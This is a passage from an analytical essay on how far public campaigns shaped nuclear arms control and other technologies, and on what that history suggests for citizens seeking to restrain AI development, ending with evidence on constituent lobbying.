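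The treaty clearly succeeded as a health measure but did much less to reduce the danger of nuclear war. The United States conducted more tests after 1963 than before, nearly all of them underground. Foreign Policy In Focus' *From the Partial Test Ban Treaty to a Nuclear Weapons Free World* notes that public pressure to stop testing faded as the fallout did. In Peace Magazine's *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War*, Wittner writes that some activists were exhausted, many thought the treaty had ended the danger, and others joined the movement against the Vietnam War. The treaty may have made later agreements easier by showing that the superpowers could reach one. If so, the campaign indirectly reduced the risk of war, though nobody has measured by how much.

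### The Freeze

By the end of the 1970s, relations between the superpowers had worsened again. American peace groups wanted their own government to stop building nuclear weapons. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told them that most Americans would support this demand if it also applied to the Soviet Union. She proposed that both countries stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, recounts that enthusiasts in western Massachusetts put the idea on the ballot in November 1980, before the movement's leaders felt ready, and won in 59 of 62 towns. Ronald Reagan, who wanted a large nuclear build-up, won the presidency on the same day. Henry Maar, in *A Force to be Reckoned With*, found that the measure passed in 30 of the 33 communities in the area that voted for Reagan.

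On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people rallied in New York, the largest political demonstration in American history to that point. That autumn, about a third of the American electorate could vote on a nuclear freeze. It won in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot and in all but three of the cities and counties. In polls taken in 1983, an average of 72 per cent of Americans supported a freeze and 20 per cent opposed it.

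The internal memos Maar studied in Reagan's presidential library leave little doubt that the freeze movement worried the White House. In April 1982 William Clark, the national security adviser, wrote that the freeze might be the administration's most important national security "opportunity and challenge". The same month, another official, Red Cavaney, warned that it would be extremely difficult to neutralise the movement completely and advised against deriding its supporters. By late May the White House had a working group to oppose the freeze. Robert McFarlane, who helped lead the group, told Wittner in 1999 that they had seen the movement as a threat to congressional funding for new weapons and perhaps to Reagan's re-election.

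Much of what these officials planned was public relations, however, so their fear of the movement does not by itself show that it won concessions. One aide argued that the administration should adopt the language of a freeze to co-opt some of the movement and "win the propaganda battle". Reagan's change of tone in those weeks may have been part of the same effort. On 17 April 1982 he said in a radio address that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told people protesting against nuclear war that he was with them. By the autumn he was saying that foreign agents had helped to start the freeze campaign, a claim that an FBI report did not support.

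There is better evidence that the movement changed what the administration did. Knopf found that Reagan's officials had meant to delay arms talks until they had finished modernising the American arsenal, but pressure from the freeze movement led them to start talks sooner and hurry to prepare proposals. George Shultz, the secretary of state, recorded in his memoir that Reagan startled him in the autumn of 1983 by saying that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go to the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The remark suggests that Reagan had political pressure in mind, although he may equally have meant the rising tension with Moscow. The television film *The Day After* also aired that autumn.

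Historians who admire Reagan, such as Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson, instead portray him as having always wanted to abolish nuclear weapons. Maar criticizes them for neglecting domestic politics. But the two accounts can be combined, as Knopf does when he writes that the freeze movement seems to have brought out an anti-nuclear streak already latent in Reagan. A president without that streak might have responded to the same pressure only by improving his speeches.

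The movement never achieved a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983 but approved money for the new MX missile the same month. The Republican-led Senate rejected a similar resolution. In 1984 the Democrats adopted the freeze in their platform and lost 49 of the 50 states. Maar argues that the movement failed at the polls because politicians had borrowed its popularity while watering down its demands, and because Reagan had announced the Strategic Defense Initiative in March 1983. This plan to shoot down incoming missiles let him promise safety from nuclear war without a freeze.

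A third reason is salience, meaning how high an issue ranks among people's concerns or their reasons for voting. Someone could tell a pollster that he favoured a freeze and then vote for Reagan because of the economy, and millions evidently did something similar. McFarlane's fears for 1984 were therefore exaggerated, but the movement was no less influential in 1982, because officials respond to what they expect voters to do.

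### The missiles in Europe

Protesters in Western Europe had a more specific target, NATO's 1979 decision to station 572 American missiles there from 1983 in answer to the Soviet SS-20. The allies had also offered to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles. Hundreds of thousands of people marched against the plan in Bonn, London and other capitals, and women set up a lasting camp outside the base at Greenham Common in England. On 18 November 1981 Reagan announced what became known as the zero option, under which NATO would cancel its missiles if the Soviet Union scrapped all of its SS-20s.

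The protesters helped shape this offer. History News Network reports that Reagan timed the speech to reach the largest European audience, and that Richard Burt of the State Department told the activist Mary Kaldor with a chuckle over a drink that evening, "We got the idea of the 'zero option' from your banners." Reagan was asking Moscow to give up missiles it already had in exchange for NATO not deploying new ones, and according to the historian John Lewis Gaddis, whom Maar cites, most observers saw the offer as a way of stalling.

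The first American missiles arrived on schedule in November 1983, despite some of the biggest demonstrations in European history, and the Soviet delegation walked out of the talks. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which required both countries to eliminate all their land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed nearly 2,700 of them. The protesters could now say they had got what they demanded, and the supporters of deployment could say that standing firm had worked.

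Supporters of rearmament argue that Moscow had no reason to give up the SS-20 until there were American missiles in Europe to trade for it. On this view, if the protesters had won in 1983, the West would have had no such missiles to trade. The argument is serious because the treaty did exchange one set of missiles for the other, and the Soviet Union returned to the talks in early 1985 even though deployment was continuing. But it doesn't explain why Moscow then accepted terms it had rejected for years, which required it to destroy far more missiles than the Americans did.

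Gorbachev's arrival explains that better. He took power in March 1985 after three elderly leaders had died in under three years, and Western protesters played no part in his selection. Wittner argues that the movement still influenced him. Gorbachev met its leaders often, and told the Washington Post in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of scientists, physicians and anti-war groups. A Soviet leader had good reason to tell an American newspaper this whether or not it was true, so his conduct is more persuasive. He stopped Soviet nuclear tests without waiting for the United States to do the same, as peace groups had urged, which would be odd if he were responding to Western strength.

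The Soviet economy was also stagnating, and Gorbachev wanted to spend less on the military and more on reform. This gave him a motive for ending the arms race in general, but it only weakly explains this treaty, because medium-range missiles were a small part of the Soviet defence budget.

The most convincing account combines several of these causes. European protest pushed Reagan into an offer he might not otherwise have made, deployment gave NATO something to trade, and Gorbachev chose to accept. Reagan then found it hard to refuse because the proposal was his own. If this is right, the protesters helped bring about the treaty, but through an offer intended to undercut them and after losing the fight they cared about most, which hardly anyone marching in 1981 could have predicted.

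### How strong is the link between protest and restraint?

Almost any theory can be made to fit the history of a single treaty, so it helps to look across the whole period. Wittner sees a correlation between the movement's high points and more vigorous arms control. According to a University of Notre Dame (2025) essay, social protest and organised advocacy have usually brought about progress on nuclear arms limitation. The essay also cites the atomic scientists' campaign in the 1940s for civilian control of atomic energy. In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) tested part of this claim statistically, analysing American willingness to enter strategic arms talks during the Cold War. Taking other possible influences into account, he found that protest was a significant source of decisions to seek talks.

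That result is stronger evidence than a correlation alone. But people protest about nuclear weapons when war seems close, and presidents have the same reason to want talks then. A statistical test can include measures of international tension, but it can't easily account for how frightened a president was.

Some of the largest agreements also came while protest was declining, which counts against Wittner's theory. By his own account, resistance to nuclear weapons declined dramatically between the mid-1960s and the mid-1970s. Yet in 1968 the superpowers signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in 1972 they agreed to their first limits on long-range missiles and on defences against them. Knopf has studied protests against missile defences in the late 1960s, but these were much smaller than the Freeze. Governments sometimes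 limit weapons for reasons of their own, such as saving money or keeping other countries from getting them. So public opinion can't have been the critical factor every time, though it may have been in 1958 or 1982.

Knopf also describes how protest gets results. A movement can threaten politicians with lost votes, as the Freeze did. It can supply arguments and allies to officials who already agree with it, or build friendships across borders, as Western peace activists did with figures in the Soviet Union. It can also make some weapons seem shameful to own, which was the main method of the campaigns against landmines and cluster bombs. More speculatively, Knopf suggests that protest makes leaders learn. Once arms control is on the agenda, officials must write briefing papers and presidents must read them. A leader who has thought about what a nuclear war would do may be more careful in a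 crisis. This effect would reduce the risk even without a treaty, but it would be nearly impossible to detect.

Most of these methods work far better in a democracy than in a dictatorship. Soviet citizens had no free elections in which they could threaten to remove Khrushchev or Brezhnev, and the police broke up independent peace groups. Western hawks therefore worried that the protests would disarm only the West. Forsberg's demand that both sides act was a good answer, but it made her movement's success depend on the Soviet government, which its members couldn't vote out.

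The historians are not neutral. Wittner is an activist who has published a memoir about his activism, Knopf took part in the Freeze as a student, and Robinson worked with Women Strike for Peace. On the other side, Martin Anderson had been one of Reagan's advisers. These ties are a reason to trust the memos and memoirs more than the historians' verdicts, though they don't make the documents less genuine. On that evidence, the protesters' influence on what governments discussed and when is well established, but their influence on the number of weapons is much less certain.

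### A ban without the nuclear powers

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) worked with governments that had no nuclear weapons to outlaw such weapons, rather than pressing nuclear-armed governments to negotiate. The first step was a series of meetings that taught diplomats about the consequences of nuclear war. In 2017, 122 states agreed on the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans its members from developing, testing, possessing, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*). ICAN won the Nobel Peace Prize that year, and the treaty entered into force in January 2021.

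The campaigners almost certainly influenced this policy, since they and a group of sympathetic governments had made it their project. But the governments they influenced had no nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the treaty's first review conference, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.N. weapons conference, warning of AI use, urges nuclear nations to ensure* (2026). The treaty then had 75 members, and another 26 countries had signed but not ratified it.

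Melissa Parke, who leads ICAN, said that the conference had influenced the nuclear powers anyway. As evidence, she noted that Britain had opened an inquiry the week before into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans, and that France had just widened its compensation for victims of its tests. The timing suggests a link, but veterans and their families had been pressing for such measures for years, and she offered no evidence that either government had acted because of the meeting. Compensation also does not make nuclear war less likely. The members also agreed on a UN programme to match communities harmed by testing with offers of help, though they put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

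The treaty's supporters never expected a nuclear-armed state to join soon. They hoped the ban would gradually make the weapons less acceptable, and that outsiders might eventually be able to press this norm on the states that have them. But the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) found that the number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, which means it has risen every year since the treaty was adopted. The ban did not cause that growth, and the arsenals might have grown faster without it. Knopf suspects that the meetings about the consequences of nuclear war may have reduced the danger more in the short run than the treaty did, because officials learned from them.

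### Warheads and treaties since the Cold War

The number of nuclear warheads peaked at about 70,300 in 1986 and had fallen to roughly 12,187 by the start of 2026, a drop of 83 per cent, with the great majority of the reduction in the 1990s (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, *Status of World Nuclear Forces*). That timing makes it difficult to credit the protesters directly. The Freeze had faded by the late 1980s, and the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, which removed the main reason for such large arsenals and left Russia too poor to maintain its own. The movement can claim some credit for the agreements that began the reductions, but less for most of the 58,000 warheads cut since the peak.

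The total number of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads. The number in military stockpiles, about 9,745, is increasing. About 2,100 of those are on high alert, ready to launch at short notice. A smaller arsenal limits how much destruction a war could cause, though thousands of warheads are still enough for a catastrophe. The risk of an accidental war depends much more on alert levels, warning systems and relations between governments than on the size of the arsenal.

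Many of the agreements that campaigners worked for, or at least welcomed, have since ended. In 2001 the United States announced its withdrawal from the 1972 treaty on missile defences, and Russia then abandoned START II, a treaty on long-range weapons. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, without protests anywhere near the scale of those in the early 1980s. The 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests has never entered into force, and the US Senate refused to ratify it in 1999. The Non-Proliferation Treaty survives, but in May 2026 its review conference ended without an agreed outcome for the third time running, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a press release from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI).

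The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. The Russian newspaper Kommersant, in *Садитесь, тройка!*, reported that for the first time since the 1970s the two countries had no arms control treaty in force, no informal understanding and no talks about a new treaty. A few older agreements for avoiding misunderstandings remain, but they do not limit arsenals. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep New START's numerical caps for a while. Washington was not interested because it did not want to limit itself while China was building up its arsenal, and it would consider a new agreement only if China took part. China, which has about 620 warheads, replies that its arsenal is far smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

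In November 2026 Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* traces the words to a joint statement that Reagan and Gorbachev issued in 1985, and before that to Reagan's 1982 address. So the Freeze probably had some influence on the words the three presidents repeated 44 years later. However, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reported that they announced no arms control talks and set no date for the dialogue on nuclear risks that they promised.

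A treaty that citizens helped to win can therefore lapse once they stop paying attention. What a campaign achieved depends on how long its effect lasted as well as how large it was. The INF Treaty is gone, but it was worth a great deal because it removed a dangerous class of missiles from Europe for about three decades, including the last years of the Cold War, when accidents were a real possibility.

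### People at decisive posts

The best-known stories about individuals and nuclear war don't involve campaigns. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped practice depth charges near the Soviet submarine B-59 to force it to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an officer on board, later said that the exhausted captain ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo, and that Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be aboard, helped calm him. Other veterans have disputed how close the captain came to firing.

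On 26 September 1983 Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre when its computers showed five incoming American missiles. He judged that a real attack would involve far more than five, distrusted the new satellite system, and reported a false alarm. He was right. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the alarm. Petrov had no power to launch anything, so a different report would not necessarily have led to war, but it would have reached nervous leaders who had only minutes to decide.

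Arkhipov and Petrov probably each changed the chance of a catastrophe more than any marcher did. They could do so because a navy had put Arkhipov on the submarine and an air defence force had put Petrov at the console. Almost nobody else could have done what they did, however brave or well informed. Their stories survive because they ended well and had a single hero, so they don't show how often one person's judgement makes a crisis worse.

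Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the first atomic bomb, in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not building one. His colleagues tested the bomb the following July, so his resignation seems to have made no difference to the outcome. He had more influence later as a founder of the Pugwash conferences, which brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War from 1957, and he shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them. Like Cousins, he used a reputation and connections that few people have to reach those in power. Ordinary citizens have no secret knowledge to withhold by resigning, and they lack the standing to be invited to Moscow.

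Ordinary citizens might still affect how much depends on people like Petrov, and whether such people are there at all. Governments decide how many missiles to keep on alert, how long leaders have to respond to a warning, and whether a person checks the warning first. Campaigners can press for changes to these policies, as they pressed for a test ban. The members of the prohibition treaty pressed for such changes at their December 2026 conference, when they warned of the risks of using AI in nuclear command and early-warning systems and called on the nuclear-armed states, none of which attended, to keep their weapons under human control.

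## How well does the nuclear comparison fit AI?

People who want AI restrained often look to the campaigns against nuclear weapons as a precedent. Both technologies could cause a catastrophe, and governments pursue both partly because they fear falling behind a rival. But critics of AI lack some advantages that the protesters of 1961 and 1982 had, and have some new ones.

### Companies, customers and staff

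Citizens have more ways to exert pressure over AI than over nuclear weapons, because private companies own most AI. Governments own nuclear weapons, so opponents had to persuade a government to restrain itself, often against its generals' advice. AI companies need customers, investors and skilled staff, any of whom can object to what a company does. A legislature can also regulate a company without giving up a weapon of its own.

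People campaigning about AI risk also face a richer opponent than anti-nuclear campaigners did. Arms manufacturers lobbied too, but each sold its warheads and missiles to a single government. In *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project*, a summary of case studies by the research group AI Impacts, Rick Korzekwa (2023) expects AI developers to keep more of the value they create than the builders of nuclear power stations could. Some of that money goes into politics. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) describes several new American political action committees that aim to elect legislators who will avoid regulating AI.

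Almost nobody wanted anyone to use a nuclear bomb, and a freeze would have taken nothing from most households. More than a billion people use AI, so a campaign against it can look like an attempt to take away something useful. This makes restraint harder to argue for, though perhaps less than it seems, because a halt to training more powerful models would leave the existing ones running. The bigger loss would be future benefits such as new medicines, which nobody expected from better warheads. But daily use also lets people form their own opinion of AI. Parents can see how a chatbot affects their child's homework, whereas finding strontium-90 in a child's tooth in 1958 took a laboratory.

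### A harm that has not happened

By the time of the Freeze, schoolchildren had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of adults remembered bombed cities from the Second World War. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that these memories helped people take the film *The Day After* personally in 1983. AI has caused no comparable disaster. When the same researchers tested messages about AI on 1,063 people, those about extinction performed worst in every demographic group, while those about jobs and children performed best. The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI, and people who like a message won't necessarily join a march. Still, the result fits the history of the test ban, when fallout in baby teeth moved people at least as much as descriptions of nuclear war.

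Experts disagree about whether AI could cause extinction, so they can't settle the question for everyone else. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to break down guests' arguments about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast. Guests who disagreed about the risk of extinction mostly disagreed about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts. For example, Yann LeCun, an AI scientist who thinks the danger is overstated, and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks superintelligence is uncontrollable, both regard extinction as unacceptable and agree on what current systems can do. They differ over how fast the technology will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. A senator who doubted the danger of fallout could be shown measurements, but one who doubts that AI could cause extinction can find an expert who agrees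 with him, which makes it harder for citizens to persuade him to act.

A serious accident could change that quickly. Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite the 2011 meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan, though he is unsure how much such events create opposition and how much they just give existing opponents examples. An accident also doesn't guarantee a sensible response. In his view, the 1986 explosion at Chernobyl was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but much of the public concluded that there should be no reactors at all.

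A campaign built on visible harms can lose public support once those harms are reduced. Public concern faded after the test ban reduced nuclear fallout. A law that protects children from chatbots could likewise satisfy most of the people who demanded it without making catastrophe any less likely.

### Warheads, chips and partial success

Satellites can photograph missile silos, and under the INF Treaty each side's inspectors watched the other destroy missiles. Software is much harder to count, because anyone with a copy can make another. Korzekwa points out that a nuclear power station under construction soon becomes obvious, whereas a data centre training an AI model may look just like one updating a search engine. Citizens who win a promise from a company or a foreign government may therefore struggle to find out whether it was kept.

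Hardware partly makes up for this. Training the most capable models takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which few factories can make, and the buildings that house them need land and a great deal of electricity. Korzekwa expects nuclear power's history to be a better guide if powerful AI continues to depend on such facilities than if common equipment is enough. The buildings also give local people something to oppose. In a survey by Heatmap, a news outlet that covers energy, only 44 per cent of Americans said they would welcome a data centre in their neighbourhood. Some communities may also face new reactors. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) lists technology firms among the main backers of new American nuclear plants, and warns that communities will resist if they carry all the risks. However, a company that one town turns away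 can build in another, so local opposition may move the danger without reducing it.

Partial success may also be worth less with AI. Someone who worries about nuclear waste will think two power stations about twice as bad as one, so every cancelled station is a gain. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might threaten the whole world, in which case restrictions as effective as those on nuclear power would still be inadequate. How much this matters depends on how dangerous each system is. Suppose that ten developers each have an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Then:

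*risk with ten developers = 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent*

*risk with five developers = 1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9 per cent*

If ten developers each pose a small, independent risk of catastrophe, stopping half of them roughly halves the total risk, which would be a great achievement. But if any developer that reached superintelligence would certainly cause a catastrophe, stopping nine of the ten would only delay it.

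### Months, not decades

Eight years passed between Randall Forsberg's proposal for a nuclear freeze and the INF Treaty. Each superpower could destroy the other throughout that time, so a movement that lost in 1983 could still matter in 1987. AI changes faster. In 2018 the best language models could barely keep a paragraph coherent, and an eight-year campaign against them would have been aimed at a technology that was obsolete by the end. This speed mostly makes it harder for citizens to influence AI, although each new model gives opponents another chance to object.

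Korzekwa thinks scientists have the most influence over a technology when it is young. Climate researchers, for instance, long avoided studying how to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight. After a prominent figure in the field broke this taboo in 2006, the number of papers increased more than twentyfold within two years. AI already has a large body of research and many people who have built careers on it, so a taboo would be far harder to establish now.

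Many organisations build AI, but the most capable models come from a handful of companies, nearly all in the United States and China, so the nuclear comparison fits better than the number of developers suggests. Americans elect legislators with authority over several of those companies, which gives them more influence than the West Germans who marched against missiles controlled by Washington and Moscow. Chinese citizens have no free elections, as was true of Soviet citizens. The greater difficulty with the comparison is that other developers are close behind the leaders, and some publish their models for anyone to download. An agreement between Washington and Moscow could end much of the nuclear arms race, but one between Washington and Beijing might not be enough for AI.

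### Scientists, taxpayers and shoppers

Governments and companies have abandoned or delayed many other technologies. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveys them in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). States have started or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and given up most of them. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union dropped plans for radioactive "death dust". The reasons were often cost, doubts about feasibility or infighting among officials, but in a few cases concern about risk or public pressure seems to have been decisive.

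Biological weapons are the clearest case of experts at work. The biologist Matthew Meselson took a summer job at the US arms control agency in 1963. He was supposed to study nuclear weapons but knew nothing about them, so he asked to work on chemical and biological weapons instead. In Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, he recalled visiting Fort Detrick, where the army made anthrax, and hearing from a colonel that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought that was the best reason to stop. Few countries could afford nuclear weapons, so the United States would only weaken itself by inventing a strategic weapon that anyone could buy.

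Meselson's argument made little headway until it reached Henry Kissinger. In 1967 Meselson helped write a letter to President Lyndon Johnson about chemical and biological weapons, and 5,000 other scientists signed it. Then Richard Nixon chose Kissinger, a friend of Meselson's from Harvard, as his national security adviser, and Kissinger asked Meselson for advice. Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. Officials still disagreed about toxins, which are poisons that living things make but chemists can also synthesise, and Kissinger favoured allowing the synthetic kind. In a memo, Meselson borrowed a line from a newspaper editorial to ask how the president could give up nerve gas "only to accept botulism", and Nixon banned both kinds of toxin. Kissinger later told Meselson that the passage on the president's credibility was the only part that had counted.

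Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, called Meselson more responsible than "any other person in the world" for the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, according to Harvard Magazine's *A celebration of Matthew Meselson* (2018). That probably gives him too much credit, and Meselson said that nobody can really be sure why such things happen. The American biological weapons programme had only just succeeded after 25 years of work, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, but one of the official reasons for ending it was that the weapons were unpredictable. Nixon also gave up little, since he kept his nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union signed the treaty while secretly expanding its own programme, so the treaty reduced the risk much less than its wording suggests.

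The American supersonic airliner is a better example of what the public can do. President Kennedy announced the project in June 1963, the day after Pan Am ordered the rival Anglo-French Concorde. *Advice and Dissent*, a book about scientists in politics, records that officials already knew about the sonic boom and the engine noise. David Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, traces the opposition from one man, Bo Lundberg, through a league founded by the Harvard physicist William Shurcliff, to a national coalition in 1970. Six months after Shurcliff founded it, the league had nine members, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Protest Blossoms as Sonic Booms*.

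Congress ended funding for the supersonic transport in March 1971, after the government had spent nearly a billion dollars. The House vote was 217 to 203, and the news agency NZPA-Reuter reported a Senate vote of 51 to 46. Suisman considers the sonic boom the key to the opponents' victory. For *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971*, John Marion Bell (1974) sent questionnaires to nearly 400 current and former members of Congress and concluded that neither the environmental nor the economic argument would have been enough alone. Boeing had abandoned its original design in 1968, and costs had risen sharply. Bell received the replies three years after the vote, and respondents disagreed about what had decided it. One supporter of the aircraft said environmental groups had plainly had a tremendous effect, while another thought most opponents had voted against it because of cost and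 other concerns.

A new House rule also helped by putting each member's vote on record in 1971. The House had previously made such decisions without recording individual votes, so a member could claim to oppose the airliner and still vote for it without constituents finding out.

Supporters of the airliner had called it inevitable and warned that foreigners would build one if Americans didn't. Foreigners did, but Concorde never earned back its development costs, so the United States lost little by stopping. Lawmakers who hold back AI can't count on losing so little. They also can't stop it by cutting public funding, as they did with the airliner, because the leading AI companies raise their money from investors and customers.

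The European public opposed genetically modified crops against most expert advice. The first large shipments of modified soya arrived in 1996, the year the British government admitted, after long denials, that "mad cow disease" had probably infected people, so shoppers were hard to reassure. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned, British supermarkets removed modified ingredients from their own products, and the European Union approved no new modified crops between late 1998 and 2004. Most EU members have since banned growing them. Reviews of the research have found that approved modified foods are no more dangerous to health than conventional ones. The campaigners therefore had great influence over policy but probably reduced the risk very little. They also did not stop the technology, because farmers in the Americas adopted it and European farmers feed imported modified soya to their animals.

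Almost everyone opposed human cloning. After Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly, President Clinton barred federal funding for cloning people within weeks, and many countries made it a crime. Scientists opposed it largely because of the danger, as Dolly was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. The public found it repugnant. There was also little money in it, because most people who want children have easier ways to have them. Cloning is a poor guide to AI because experts led the opposition, the public supported them, and hardly anyone took the other side.

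### Nuclear power as a warning

Opponents of nuclear power won more than opponents of nuclear weapons did. According to Jeffrey Heninger's case study for AI Impacts, *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), the American movement against nuclear power began with local protests that stopped a plant at Bodega Bay, California, in the early 1960s. The movement never defeated nuclear power in national politics, but regulators kept tightening the safety rules, sometimes while a plant was half built. Reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Heninger could not determine whether activists intended the rise in cost or regulators simply had no reason to care about it.

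In other countries, the public's influence is clearer. After Chernobyl, between 70 and 80 per cent of Italian voters backed the anti-nuclear side in a referendum, and Italy had closed all four of its plants by 1990. In Germany, protest against a plant at Wyhl grew into a national movement and helped produce the Green Party. The Fukushima accident set off huge protests there in 2011, and Angela Merkel's government decided to close every German reactor. The last one shut in April 2023.

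Critics argue that these victories killed people. Coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, gas about 3 and nuclear power about 0.03, according to figures that Heninger takes from Our World in Data. A fifth of American electricity is about 800 terawatt-hours a year. If nuclear power produced that much instead of coal:

*deaths with coal = 800 × 25 = 20,000 a year*

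*deaths with nuclear power = 800 × 0.03 = 24 a year*

Heninger cites an estimate by Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha that closing half of Germany's nuclear plants caused 1,100 extra deaths a year. They put the added running costs and climate damage at $3.4 billion a year, and the benefit of less waste and a lower risk of accidents at $0.2 billion. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says the closures also made Germany more dependent on Russian fuel.

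The American figure is an upper estimate because it assumes that every new reactor would have replaced coal. If the reactors had replaced gas, the saving would be about 2,400 deaths a year, and gas and wind have since displaced much of the coal. The death rates are also based on past accidents, so they leave out the chance of a much worse one and the risk that civilian technology helps a country build a bomb. And Germany could have closed its coal plants first. These points reduce the damage but don't eliminate it. A movement with sincere members and real influence seems to have left people less safe because it compared nuclear power with an ideal alternative rather than with the fuel utilities would burn instead.

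People who oppose slowing AI similarly argue that delay would cost lives, because AI might cure diseases. The argument is reasonable, but nuclear power doesn't settle it, because no reactor accident could kill most of humanity, as an AI catastrophe might. Whether delay costs more lives than it saves depends on how likely such a catastrophe is, and there is no record of past accidents from which to estimate that.

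Nuclear power also shows how a protest movement's victory can last. Arms control treaties lapsed when the public stopped paying attention, but the restrictions on reactors stayed in place for decades. Korzekwa suggests this is because regulators take the blame when something they approved goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well. For better or worse, an AI regulator with the power to refuse permission might be just as cautious long after the protests ended.

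### The campaigns nobody remembers

These cases can't show how often public opposition works, because people chose them for their outcomes. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. It finds them by brainstorming, searching the literature and asking around. These methods are a fair way to show that restraint is possible, but they can't produce a success rate. The group's *Incentivized technologies not pursued* describes only three cases that it has investigated. Modified crops and human genetic engineering are on a longer list of plausible cases.

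Suppose campaigners had opposed 100 technologies and stopped five. All 100 campaigns would have had brave people, but someone who read a book about only the five successes might easily conclude that persistence works. To find out how often such campaigns succeed, researchers would need a list of contested technologies compiled without regard to how each dispute ended, and nobody seems to have made one.

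Maas thinks there is also a bias in the other direction. People remember the weapons that governments built better than those they decided against, and later assume that the abandoned ones would never have worked. He has collected about 160 candidate cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, though many still need checking. He is probably right that restraint is more common than people assume. But a long list of abandoned technologies is weak evidence of citizens' influence unless citizens helped stop them, and some cases have more ordinary explanations. Maas attributes the early decline of electric cars to the belief that petrol cars were more masculine, but poor batteries would account for much of it.

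Catastrophic risks also distort the historical evidence. If the Cuban missile crisis had ended in nuclear war, there might be no historians to record the peace movement's failure. The record we have comes only from a world that avoided that war, so it may make both luck and protest look more reliable than they were.

Comparing places that faced the same technology avoids some of these problems. Campaigners fought Concorde in Britain and a rival airliner in the United States, but only the Americans stopped their aircraft before it flew. France also had large anti-nuclear protests, yet it now gets about 70 per cent of its electricity from reactors. Its government had announced the nuclear programme after the 1973 oil crisis without a public or parliamentary debate. In Italy, voters decided the matter themselves, and in the United States, Congress had to approve money for the airliner every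 year. Other differences between these countries also mattered, including France's lack of oil, but opponents did better where a project could not continue without approval from people they could influence. Companies in the United States need no such approval from the government or voters to train a more powerful AI model.

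## Do letters, calls and meetings move lawmakers?

Legislators could require AI companies to get permission before training a more powerful model, so campaigners urge worried citizens to write to them. It is hard to tell whether this works, because campaigns concentrate on politicians they think they can win over, who might have voted as asked anyway. To avoid this problem, political scientists choose at random which legislators hear from constituents, then compare their votes with those of the other legislators.

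### Experiments in state legislatures

*Call Your Legislator* (2015), by Daniel Bergan and Richard Cole, describes an experiment in Michigan in which constituents telephoned a randomly chosen group of state legislators to support a bill against bullying in schools. The calls raised a legislator's probability of supporting the bill by about 12 percentage points. In an earlier experiment in New Hampshire, *Does Grassroots Lobbying Work?* (2009), Bergan tested emails in favour of smoke-free workplaces and found an effect of about 20 points.

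How much 12 points matter depends on how many votes a bill still needs. Suppose that a bill's fate depends on ten undecided members, each with a 50 per cent chance of voting for it. If it needs six of them, it has a 38 per cent chance of passing. If phone calls raise each member's chance to 62 per cent, the bill's chance rises to 68 per cent. If it needs nine of the ten, the same calls raise its chance only from 1 to 6 per cent. (The example assumes that the members decide independently, which party discipline makes unlikely.)

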